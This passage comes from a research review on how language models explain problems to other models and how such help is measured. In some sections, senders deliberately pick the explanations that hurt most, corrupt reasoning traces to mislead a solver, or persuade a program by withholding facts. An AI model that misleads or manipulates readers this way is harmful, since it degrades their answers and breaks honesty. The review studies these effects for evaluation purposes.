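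The full results for Flan-T5-XL explaining StrategyQA questions to Flan-T5-Large were as follows.

| How the sender chose problems | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Highest expected utility first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| The same, without the correct answers | 58.5 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
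| Highest true utility first | 58.5 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |
| Lowest expected utility first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

With a budget to explain 20% of the problems, choosing them by expected utility gave accuracy 7 points higher than choosing them at random. Accuracy peaked at 71% with only 40% of the problems explained. Explaining the last fifth of the problems lowered accuracy by 7 points, because those explanations introduced many more errors than they corrected.

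For true utility, the solver reported its actual confidence with and without each explanation. Accuracy rose to 76% at a 20% budget and peaked at 81%. This is an upper limit and impractical as a working method, because the solver has to read every explanation before the sender can decide which ones to send. But it can be used to estimate how much the explanations help and harm. At the peak, the sender has sent nearly all the explanations that repair an answer and held back nearly all those that spoil one. Out of 100 problems, the explanations must therefore repair at least 23 answers (81.5 − 58.5) and spoil at least 18 (81.5 − 63.0). These effects mostly cancel out, so explaining everything raises accuracy by only 4.5 points.

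In the 7-point result, the sender calculated expected utility using the correct answers, which a real sender would not have. When Flan-T5-XL treated its own answers as correct instead, its advantage over random choice at a 20% budget fell to 2 points. If the sender is wrong about a problem, its explanation will usually support the wrong answer, and the formula will count the solver's agreement as a success. LLaMA-65B, which is wrong less often, kept a 4-point advantage when it explained to LLaMA-7B without the correct answers. Much of the original 7-point advantage probably came from knowing which explanations were bad, which requires little understanding of the solver.

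### Misleading the solver

A sender can also use the ranking to do harm by first explaining the problems where it expects its explanation to hurt most. At a 60% budget, this lowered Flan-T5-Large's accuracy from 58.5% to 50.8%, roughly chance. The sender had not been told to deceive when it wrote these explanations, and the drop came entirely from the choice of which ones to send.

Saha and colleagues also tested false explanations. They edited human explanations to make them untrue, for example by saying that strawberries grow "high up on the tree", and gave them to the sender as examples to imitate. At budgets from 20% to 80%, the solver scored only about 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary explanations and stayed above its unaided baseline. Flan-T5-XL may have been poor at imitating the false examples. A more capable sender could presumably lower the score much more, since the solver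 adopted whatever reasoning it received.

### Changing what the explanation says

So far the sender had adapted to the solver only by choosing when to give an explanation. To adapt the explanations themselves, Saha and colleagues collected cases in which the solver had failed with its own reasoning but succeeded with a human explanation. They put these cases in the sender's prompt, hoping it would write more explanations like the ones that had helped. For comparison, they made another version of the prompt with human explanations picked at random.

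With LLaMA-65B explaining to LLaMA-7B, the personalised explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points at a 20% budget (p = 0.09, so a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance). When the sender explained every problem, accuracy was almost the same, at 69.6% against 69.4%. With the Flan-T5 pair, the personalised explanations were ahead by 1.5 points at a 20% budget and very slightly behind at 100%. Saha and colleagues concluded that the effect may be small.

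The researchers noticed that the personalised explanations were shorter, simpler and more to the point. One question was whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. In the ordinary explanation, the sender wrote that she is an American actress and that the university is a private one in the Ivy League. In the personalised version, it wrote that she attended Princeton, and LLaMA-7B answered correctly only with this version. But the fact about Princeton would help almost any reader. To show that the sender had adapted to LLaMA-7B in particular, the researchers would need to swap explanations between solvers, which was also not done in the experiment with named solvers.

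Explanations had a more lasting use as worked examples. Over five rounds, LLaMA-65B added two explained problems per round to LLaMA-7B's prompt, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other questions rose from about 55% to 61.6%. It reached 57.9% with the same number of examples but no explanations, and fell to 53.9% with explanations it had written itself. Most of the improvement came in the second round, when the prompt held only four examples. The final score is close to the 61.1% that LLaMA-7B achieved in the other experiments with human-written examples in its prompt. LLaMA-65B therefore produced a good substitute for human examples, but this is a more modest achievement than teaching the solver something that human examples could not.

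### Working out what the reader lacks

When a reader is known to be weak, the sender can follow a rule of thumb, such as adding steps and using simpler words, or it can use the reader's mistakes to infer what the reader is missing. These approaches produce different explanations when readers are equally weak for different reasons. One student might multiply fractions as if adding them, and get 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Another might add fractions as if multiplying them, and get 3/10 for 1/5 + 2/5. A rule of thumb gives both students the same lesson, while a sender that infers the misconception gives the first student multiplication problems and the second addition problems.

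In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) built simulated students with these misconceptions and with others about English past tenses and mathematical functions. The sender picked one example at a time, saw the student's guess and then revealed the right answer. GPT-4 taught better than a random choice of examples but clearly worse than ATOM, a program that explicitly estimated the student's misconception and chose examples to correct it. At the end of the lesson, GPT-4 identified the kind of student correctly every time for verbs, 67% of the time for fractions and 53% of the time for functions, where guessing between the two kinds would give 50%. Its accuracy for functions had fallen from 64% after ten examples. Ross and Andreas suspected that GPT-4 gave too much weight to the student's latest answers, which were mostly correct by then.

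Newer models do better when the task is clearly laid out. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a puzzle about routes. To mentalize is to reason about what somebody else knows or wants. In the puzzle, a learner moves down a network of points and collects the reward at each one. It always takes the best route it knows, but it does not know all the connections. The sender sees the whole network and one route the learner took, and may reveal one connection to the learner.

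In the example from the instructions, the learner passes through points worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. From the second of these points there is also a connection to one worth 3. A learner that knew about it would have used it, so it must be missing from the learner's knowledge, and revealing it raises the total to 6. The ideal sender in this puzzle does the same calculation for every connection:

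value of revealing a connection = Σ P(knowledge | route taken) × (best total with the connection − best total without it)

The sum runs over everything the learner might know. As in Saha and colleagues' formula, the sender compares the outcome with and without help, but here it also has to weigh what the learner might be missing.

A much simpler rule is to reveal the connection between the two points with the highest combined reward. This gives the same answer in the example above, but it fails when the learner has already used that connection, because revealing it again adds nothing. Harootonian and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of the ideal sender, the simple rule and several other strategies. The ideal sender matched most models best, and it remained a better match than the simple rule on test networks designed so that the simple rule gave bad advice. People were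 more divided, with some inferring what the learner knew and others relying on shortcuts. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, the earlier study that introduced the puzzle, attributes the use of shortcuts to the mental effort that inference takes.

Harootonian and colleagues also asked the models to list three connections that the learner probably did not know before choosing one to reveal. This exercise had improved people's teaching, and the benefit lasted after the exercise stopped. The models listed sensible connections, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. They may already have been making the inference, or they may have chosen without using the list. The researchers also cautioned that a model could have learned a complex shortcut that matches the ideal sender's choices without representing the learner's knowledge.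 The puzzle is also much easier than explaining maths in one respect, because the instructions specify exactly how the learner makes decisions.

The sender in the puzzle also receives its evidence without having to ask for it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a persuasion game played both with and without this advantage. The sender tried to get a simple program to choose one of three policy proposals. Two particular facts would persuade the program, but if it learned everything, it would choose a different proposal. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. When OpenAI's o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it succeeded 65% of the time. When it had to find out by asking, it succeeded 6% of the time, no better than revealing facts at random. People succeeded 22% of the time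 when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask for it.

Without that information, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap with the older o1-preview, which succeeded 78% of the time with the information but did not reliably beat chance without it. In persuasion, unlike cooperation, the sender gains by holding facts back. The failure could also come from poor planning over several turns, or from the program being unusually unhelpful. Still, a sender that starts explaining before finding out what its reader doesn't know would have the same trouble in a cooperative task.

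Even a sender that has the evidence may not use it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring, argues that the real test of a tutor's estimate of a student is whether it changes what the tutor does. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, ran a similar test on 75 moments from algebra lessons. They deleted information such as the student's errors from the prompt and measured how much the advice changed. Only one of 15 comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. In that comparison, the student's errors were removed from Llama3-70B's prompt. But the test compared each change with the difference between randomly paired pieces of advice, and most pairs concerned different moments in the lessons, so a tutor could have adapted substantially to the student's errors and still failed.

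### Writing for a type of reader

Models adjust readily when told who the reader is. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologists Isaacs and Clark found that New Yorkers described pictures of their city differently depending on whether the listener knew it. A listener who knew New York might hear "Citicorp Building", while a stranger would hear about the building with the slanted roof. *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* (Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues, 2025) gave three models pictures of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. The user claimed either to live in the city shown or to live in an isolated region outside the United States and never to have travelled abroad.

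All three models wrote more for the stranger. GPT-4o's average rose from 75 words to 88, and GPT-4-turbo's from 126 to 165. They also used fewer proper nouns, whose share of GPT-4o's words fell from 3% to 1%. When the user wanted enough detail to draw the scene, the difference in length disappeared for two of the three models, presumably because any reader would need a full description for that.

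People also shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on, because they have already agreed on what to call things. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo seemed to do this too over three turns, but the user's messages were also getting shorter. When Ryskin and colleagues kept the length of those messages constant, the shortening became weaker, and with a grid of 16 pictures GPT-4o's second description was about 34 words longer than its first. The models seem to have been matching the user's style more than building on shared knowledge. Nobody tested whether a reader could identify the pictures, so it is also unclear whether the longer descriptions for strangers were any more useful to them.

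A general sense of what readers find easy can still help a lot. Ross and Andreas also had people learn a mystery function from GPT-4 or ATOM in ten-minute sessions. GPT-4 guessed which of two misconceptions a person had with 53% accuracy, barely better than chance, while ATOM's accuracy was 71%. Yet people learned about equally well from both, and better than from random examples. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers and work up, whereas ATOM started with larger ones because they ruled out more wrong answers. Small numbers are probably easier for people to work with, whatever their misconception.

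## Scoring help and harm separately when neither model knows the other

A sender can help a solver it knows nothing about. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, studied this case by telling neither model which model the other was. The sender therefore could not tailor its output to the solver, and it passed on its own reasoning trace rather than an explanation written for another model. The researchers also ran every solver without help first, so they could count the wrong answers that a trace corrected separately from the right answers it made wrong.

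Four senders and seven solvers made 28 pairs. The senders included DeepSeek-R1 and Phi4-Reasoning, both trained to reason at length, and a Llama3.1 model. The solvers ranged from Gemma2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Llama3.1-70B. Each pair worked through four benchmarks: GSM8K, the easier arithmetic problems of SVAMP, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC, and CommonsenseQA. A sender wrote one trace per question, and all seven solvers read that same trace, so no solver had the advantage of a better trace. To measure harm, the researchers told each sender to corrupt its own trace.

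The revised version of November 2026, *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, uses three measures:

verifiability = questions on which the solver reaches the sender's answer / all questions

correctability = unaided errors that the solver gets right with the ordinary trace / all unaided errors

deceptiveness = unaided right answers that the solver gets wrong with the corrupted trace / all unaided right answers

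Verifiability is measured regardless of whether the sender's answer is right. The other two scores have different denominators, which vary a lot between solvers. Of 833 GSM8K questions, Gemma2-2B answered 40 correctly on its own and Phi4-14B answered 456. Gemma2-2B's deceptiveness score is therefore based on 40 questions, presumably some of the easiest.

### From percentages to answers

Llama3.1-70B got 304 of the 833 GSM8K questions right unaided and 529 wrong. Averaged over the four senders, its correctability was 99.2% and its deceptiveness 36%:

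0.992 × 529 ≈ 525 errors repaired

0.36 × 304 ≈ 109 right answers lost

It would be a mistake to subtract one from the other and call the result the gain, because the repairs came from ordinary traces and the losses from corrupted ones. If a is the unaided accuracy, C the correctability and h the share of right answers that an ordinary trace spoils, then

gain from ordinary traces = (1 − a)C − ah

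For Llama3.1-70B this is 63 percentage points minus 36.5h. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report h, and it may not be zero. *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, a related study of traces passed between models, counted changes in both directions. It found that some ways of producing a trace corrected errors, while others turned right answers into wrong ones.

The same percentages can also have very different effects on different solvers. Suppose some of the traces in a working system are flawed, ordinary traces never spoil a right answer, and flawed ones never repair a wrong one. Llama3.1-70B would then do better on GSM8K with traces than without them until about 83% were flawed, because it has so many errors to repair. A solver that gets 90 of 100 ARC questions right unaided, and has the average ARC scores of 64.0% for correctability and 27.9% for deceptiveness, has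 far fewer. Ordinary traces on all 100 questions would repair 6.4 of its answers, and flawed traces on all 100 would spoil 25.1, so it would do better without traces once more than about 20% were flawed.

### How easily solvers reached the sender's answer

The averages over all 28 pairs were as follows.

| Benchmark | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
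| SVAMP | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

High verifiability is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary traces end with the sender's answer, so a solver that copied the last line would score 100%. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that small models reading finished working usually adopt the answer stated at the end, even when the steps before it lead to a different one. The 80.5% on CommonsenseQA is rather low for a solver that can see the answer, although guessing among five options would give only 20%.

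Aggarwal and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower scores on science and common sense. The first is that several options in a multiple-choice question can seem plausible, whereas a chain of arithmetic leads to one value. The second is that solvers already knew many of the science and common-sense answers, so they could fall back on their own answers. The researchers acknowledged that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

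Mistral-7B accounts for much of the difference. It matched the sender on 97% of GSM8K questions but only 42% of ARC and 33% of CommonsenseQA questions, while every other solver matched it on at least 77% of each. Without Mistral-7B, the average on both ARC and CommonsenseQA would be about 88%, which roughly halves the gap with the maths benchmarks.

Verifiability and correctability scores are also hard to reconcile for some solvers. Gemma3-12B got 162 GSM8K questions right unaided and 671 wrong, and it repaired 61.9% of those errors, which leaves about 256 wrong answers. Verifiability on GSM8K differed by only two points across the seven solvers, so Gemma3-12B could have disagreed with the sender on at most about 45 questions. The sender would then have to be wrong on at least 200 questions, which is very unlikely because Llama3.1-70B repaired nearly all its errors with the senders' traces.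 Gemma3-12B probably answered under different conditions for the two measures. If so, a high verifiability score does not show that the solver would adopt the sender's answer in the correctability test.

### Help varied with the solver, harm with the sender

How much a trace helped depended mostly on which model read it. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest average scores, in percentage points.

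| Measure and benchmark | Across seven solvers | Across four senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correctability, GSM8K | 50 | 6 |
| Correctability, ARC | 50 | 17 |
| Correctability, CommonsenseQA | 34 | 12 |
| Deceptiveness, GSM8K | 35 | 66 |

Even if solvers and senders vary equally, seven scores tend to spread about 1.3 times as far as four when scores are normally distributed. This difference is much too small to explain the pattern in correctability, and it is in the opposite direction to the pattern in deceptiveness.

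Size did not predict which solvers would benefit. On GSM8K, Llama3.2-3B repaired 80.9% of its errors, while the much larger Falcon3-10B repaired only 48.9%. The same solver could also use traces well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Llama3.1-70B's correctability fell from 99.2% on GSM8K to 45.1% on ARC. Some of that drop may come from the questions, because correctability is calculated only on those the solver initially got wrong. A strong solver's few errors on an easy benchmark are likely to be on unusually hard or badly worded questions.

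Aggarwal and colleagues supported the pattern with a measure of how well rankings agree, written τ (Kendall's tau). For each solver, they ranked the four senders by score and then compared the rankings. Suppose one solver's scores put the senders in the order A, B, C, D and another's in the order A, B, D, C. Four senders make six pairs, and the rankings agree on five of them:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67

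Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The researchers also ranked the seven solvers for each sender and compared those rankings in the same way.

| Measure | Agreement on how senders rank | Agreement on how solvers rank |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Correctability | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Deceptiveness | 0.60 | 0.26 |

For correctability, a τ of 0.67 means that two senders' results put about five in six pairs of solvers in the same order. The τ of 0.13 for senders means that two solvers' results put 57% of pairs of senders in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. So solvers that benefited from one sender's traces mostly benefited from another's, but senders' helpfulness was barely consistent across solvers. For deceptiveness, senders whose corrupted traces misled one solver tended to mislead the rest.

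This consistency does not establish what caused the differences. DeepSeek-R1 came last for deceptiveness on every benchmark because it often refused to corrupt its trace and returned a correct one. Every solver then read the same correct trace, so DeepSeek-R1 would rank low with all of them. Much of the 66-point spread therefore reflects how often models followed the instruction, rather than how persuasive their flawed reasoning was. The corrupted traces also varied in quality. Of those on which all annotators agreed, 24.5% were incoherent, and an incoherent trace may lead a solver to a wrong answer without persuading it of anything.

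Senders may differ little in correctability because the ordinary traces all end with the right answer, which a solver can copy regardless of the sender. The corrupted traces left the answer out, so a solver had to follow the reasoning further to be misled. The two measures therefore differ in the kind of text the solver read as well as in whether the text was right.

Phi4-14B resisted corrupted traces best on all four benchmarks, ahead of Llama3.1-70B, a model five times its size, so replacing a solver with a larger model may not give more protection against misleading traces.

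To check whether the models had memorised the original questions, the researchers repeated the experiment on 250 new questions per benchmark, which Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote in the same style. The main patterns were the same. On GSM8K, average correctability was 75.3% with the new questions and 73.2% with the old, and deceptiveness was 50.1% and 49.2%. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out that the unaided scores were too low for some other reason.

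### Unaided scores that look too low

Gemma3-12B answered 50 of 757 ARC questions correctly on its own, or 6.6%. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 189 right, and rarely more than 25 above or below that. If the score of 50 reflected the model's actual choices, the model would have to be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them.

Other researchers got very different results from the same models.

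| Solver and benchmark | Unaided, in the transfer experiment | Elsewhere, answering at once | Elsewhere, with written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 6.6% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, GSM8K | 19.4% | | 90.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B, GSM8K | 36.5% | 37.0% to 39.1% | 85.6% to 96.1% |

The ARC comparison comes from *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the benchmark. The GSM8K score for Gemma3-12B comes from *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). The scores for Llama3.1-70B come from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which compares models answering with and without written reasoning.

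The low scores seem to have two causes. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-70B scored almost the same as when it has to answer immediately, so it probably had no room to write out its steps. Smaller models lose even more in that format. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 85% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 9% without them, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 90% with them and 20% without. Gemma3-12B's 19.4% fits this pattern.

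Gemma3-12B's 6.6% on ARC was probably caused by a formatting failure. The model may have written out its chosen option in words, for instance, when the marking program was checking for a letter. Lack of room to reason cannot explain the score, because most ARC questions require a fact rather than a calculation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Llama3.1-70B scored 93.6% on ARC-Challenge when it answered at once and 95.0% when it wrote out its reasoning.

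Failures like this are common and can be very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a run in which the marking program could read only 2 of 1,000 answers from a Gemma-4 model. Both were correct, so the model scored 100% on the readable answers and 0.2% overall. In the EngGPT2 comparison, one model's ARC-Challenge score rose from 45.7% to 75.4% when the prompt and answer-extraction method changed. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on more reliable marking, reports that a standard text-matching program failed to find an answer in 97.6% of one small model's ARC-Challenge responses and in 0.0% of Gemma3-12B's. Gemma3-12B's answers are therefore readable under some conditions, and the fault probably lies in how the unaided run asked for or marked them.

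Failures to extract answers can lower even the comparison scores. Llama3.1-70B's score of 85.6% with written working comes from a run in which the marking program could not extract 10.5% of the answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the share it could not extract fell to 0.1% and the score rose to 96.1%.

Aggarwal and colleagues do not include the prompt for the unaided run in their paper, so its exact instructions are uncertain. Whatever the instructions were, the score of 50 out of 757 is strange enough to need an explanation.

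### What a low baseline does to the scores

When the marking program misses a correct answer, the question joins the solver's "errors". A trace that shows the solver the expected form of the answer can then repair it without helping with the science at all. Let W be the number of questions the solver really gets wrong and F the number it would get right if the program could read its answers. If traces repair a share c of the first group and f of the second,

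measured correctability = (cW + fF)/(W + F)

If Gemma3-12B's true ARC accuracy is 88.2%, it gets about 89 of the 757 questions wrong, and the other 618 of its 707 recorded errors are false. As an illustration, if traces repaired 40% of the real errors and 95% of the false ones, measured correctability would be (36 + 587)/707, or 88%, more than twice the true 40%. The assumption about false errors is reasonable because Gemma3-12B, when given a trace, matched the sender's answer on at least 77% of ARC questions, and a match could be recorded only if the program could read its answer.

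Gemma3-12B's faulty baseline is also a serious problem for the average, because that model accounts for half of the seven solvers' 1,418 recorded errors on ARC. Averaging over pairs limits its influence to one-seventh, but averaging over questions would make the result depend mainly on this one solver.

False errors make the deceptiveness score less reliable in another way, by shrinking the set of right answers that a corrupted trace could turn wrong. For Gemma3-12B on ARC, that set has only 50 questions. A score of 28% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the 50 that happened to be readable may not be typical.

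The faulty baselines also weaken the evidence that help depends on the solver. Each solver has one unaided score for all four senders. If that score is too low, the solver's correctability shifts for every sender, and the rankings of solvers will agree across senders for that reason alone. Some of the 50-point spread on ARC may therefore reflect which solvers had trouble with the format. Comparisons between senders are safer because a solver's unaided errors are the same whichever sender helps it.

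Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful answers. They examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning from this method and found that most had substantially understated how well the models did before training. In quite a few cases, the original model, measured properly, did better than the trained one. Better prompts and answer extraction could have produced some of the reported improvement without any training.

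The lack of room to work raises a different doubt about GSM8K. The recorded errors there may be genuine, since Llama3.1-70B does fail most of these problems when it must answer at once. But if it can solve 96.1% of them with its own working, and the 833 questions are typical, it would get all but about 32 right without a sender. Traces repaired 525 of its answers, so at least 490 of the repairs were on problems it could probably have solved by itself, given room to work.

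## Does the solver reason from the message or copy the answer out of it?

The traces that Aggarwal and colleagues gave their solvers ended with the sender's answer, so a solver could score well without following any of the reasoning. One way to find out what a solver uses is to reveal the trace gradually and see when the solver starts getting the problem right. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut each trace into ten parts and gave solvers progressively longer opening sections. They ran each test with both solvers that had to answer immediately and solvers that could continue the reasoning.

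### Ten beginnings and two ways to answer

Three senders and four solvers made twelve pairs, and each pair worked through three benchmarks. AIME is an American school maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has academic multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which the solver must use clues to fill in a whole grid of who lives in which house, with which pet, drink and so on. The models scored as follows when working alone with their own reasoning.

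| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | sender | 84% | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | sender | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | sender | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | solver | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| SmolLM3-3B | solver | 40% | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | solver | 37% | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | solver | 16% | 41% | 8% |

The researchers always gave the solver the problem. They left its reasoning section empty or put in the first tenth of the sender's trace, the first two tenths, and so on up to the whole trace. They then either closed the section and asked for the final answer at once, or left it open so that the solver continued from where the sender's text stopped. Each solver had five tries at each length, and its most common answer counted.

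Two AIME problems show why this helps to separate copying from reasoning. In one, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is for how many starting piles of up to 2,024 tokens Bob can force a win. Early in its trace, GPT-OSS-20B had written only the rule that a pile of n is lost for the player to move if n − 1 and n − 4 are both won. A solver still has to apply the rule from 0 upwards and notice that the lost piles are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on, which leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Then it has to count them:

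404 + 405 = 809

That is a lot to do without writing anything down, but manageable for a solver that can list the small cases.

The other problem asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b, c add up to 300 and satisfy a further equation. Here GPT-OSS-20B had already simplified that equation to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The solver still needs the idea that this is the same as (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so one of the numbers must be 100. There are 201 ways to split the remaining 200 between the other two, and the triple 100, 100, 100 turns up three times:

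3 × 201 − 2 = 601

In both cases DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed without a message and succeeded when it continued from the sender's opening. It could not have copied the answer, because the sender had not reached it yet.

### Finding where the answer first appears

Cheng and colleagues defined answer leakage as the earliest of the ten beginnings in which the sender explicitly states the correct answer. For AIME, a program searched the text for the correct number standing on its own. For the other benchmarks, a DeepSeek model picked the earliest beginning in which the sender gave the complete answer in one continuous statement. The researchers checked 50 of the model's judgments on each benchmark and agreed with all of them, though a judge with a 2% error rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing a check of 50.

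The AIME program can detect leakage too early or too late. If the answer is 12, it may match a 12 that the sender wrote for some other reason. It can be late because many AIME problems ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Once the sender has written 7/12, the solver only has to add 7 and 12, but the program doesn't detect the leak until 19 appears. The sender has effectively given away the answer before writing it in its final form, as with the 6/216 in the dice problem.

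*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a test that would catch many such cases. An explanation leaks if a model can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. To stop leaking explanations from dominating the score, the method calculates the gain for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then averages the two. Suppose 90 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while 10 do not leak and raise it by 4. The ordinary average is 27.4 points and the adjusted one is 17.

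Detecting leaked answers is harder than the perfect score on 50 cases suggests. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, also gave solvers progressively longer beginnings of traces from 12 senders, and tested their leakage detectors against hand-labelled sentences. On MATH, their text-matching program caught 74% of the sentences that gave the answer, and 92% of the sentences it flagged were real leaks. On science and logic questions, a third of the sentences that a language model flagged were false alarms.

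Senders usually stated the answer late in their traces, at a median of 87% to 89% of the way through. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded the trace beginnings that contained the answer, the ranking of senders stayed much the same. The main exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from first to sixth on MATH as solvers' average with its traces dropped from 60% to 43%. Some of that drop may have come from losing the later, more informative parts of the traces, but OpenReasoning-32B's average stayed at 58% after the same exclusion.

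### When solvers first got the problem right

When given the whole trace, solvers nearly matched the sender in both modes. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. The modes differed in how early in the trace solvers reached that level.

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once: first success before leakage | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
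| Continuing to reason: first success before leakage | 88.11% | not reported | 77.1% |

The AIME figures cover only cases where the sender was right and the solver was right at least once. In these cases, 94.5% of first successes came at or after leakage when solvers had to answer immediately, but 88.11% came before leakage when they could continue.

On one AIME problem, the sender stated the right answer 70% of the way through its trace. When solvers had to answer immediately, none was right before that point, and several switched to the right answer together after it. When the same solvers could continue reasoning before answering, several were right earlier, at different points in the trace.

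Across all of AIME, the four solvers' accuracy rose almost together when they answered immediately, although their unaided scores ranged from 16% to 46%. If they had been working out missing steps, the better solvers should have pulled ahead. Copying is the most natural explanation, but the timing of the rise alone cannot prove it, because a sender often finishes the derivation and states the answer in the same tenth of the trace.

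On ZebraLogic, the 40.1% is weak evidence of reasoning because the sender had already stated an average of 82.8% of the grid's cells by the time solvers first succeeded in the answer-at-once mode. That is about 17 cells in a grid of 20, and elimination may settle the rest. Solvers that could continue needed only 37.7%, or 7 or 8 cells out of 20, so they must have worked out much more of the grid themselves.

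The MMLU-Pro figure has a different explanation. Solvers often know the answer already or can narrow down the options, and they can also guess correctly by luck. With ten options, a solver that guessed afresh at each point would have a 52% chance of being right at least once in seven points. Luck has a smaller effect in practice because real solvers repeat their guesses and the vote over five tries reduces it further. On AIME, a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

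### Taking the answer out of the message

A more direct test for copying is to delete the answer and see whether the solver still succeeds. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, removed every sentence that stated an answer and gave the rest of the reasoning trace to a solver that had to answer immediately. Accuracy did not measurably change on MMLU-Pro or medical exam questions, and it fell by about half a point on a set of logic questions. Cutting more and more off the end of the trace lowered accuracy gradually, with no sudden drop where the conclusion had been.

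This does not mean the solvers followed the argument. In one set of 1,500 MMLU-Pro trials, Wang and Wei scrambled the traces to different degrees.

| What the solver saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Trace with all its words in random order | 69.6% |
| Trace cut into three-word pieces, in random order | 78.3% |
| Trace with its sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Complete trace | 84.2% |

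More than half of the gain remained when the words of the trace were jumbled. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the words had to come from reasoning about the question. The solver seems able to recognise which option the sender's words and short phrases point to, without copying the answer or working through the steps. This is possible in multiple-choice questions because the right answer is among the options. AIME problems have no options, which may be why solvers had to wait for the number to appear in the trace.

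### What the solver could do without a message

A success before leakage counts even if the solver could have solved the problem without a message, so the 88.11% includes an unknown number of problems where the trace didn't help. The curve has to start with none of the trace shown, using the same solver, the same prompt and the same freedom to reason. On MMLU-Pro, the solvers' results already differed without any trace, and the solvers that could reason did well, so Cheng and colleagues were reluctant to credit the traces for those solvers' later successes.

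Leaving out the zero point can also hide harm. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had Llama-3.1-8B continue traces by Gemma-3-4B on 5,000 MATH problems. Llama scored 47.8% on its own, 43.6% when the trace was cut early, 53.2% when it was cut in the middle and 63.8% when it was cut late. The early cut lowered Llama's score, but the three continuation scores alone show only a steady rise. Part of the loss may come from the prompt, which was different for continuing a trace than for solving alone.

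For AIME, Cheng and colleagues found that the solver was wrong at zero and then right before leakage in 494 of the 1,080 combinations of pair and problem. A language model judged that the sender had mainly supplied an approach in 235 of these cases, as in the token game, and concrete intermediate results in 234, as in the problem with three numbers. The other 25 were unclear. The researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42.

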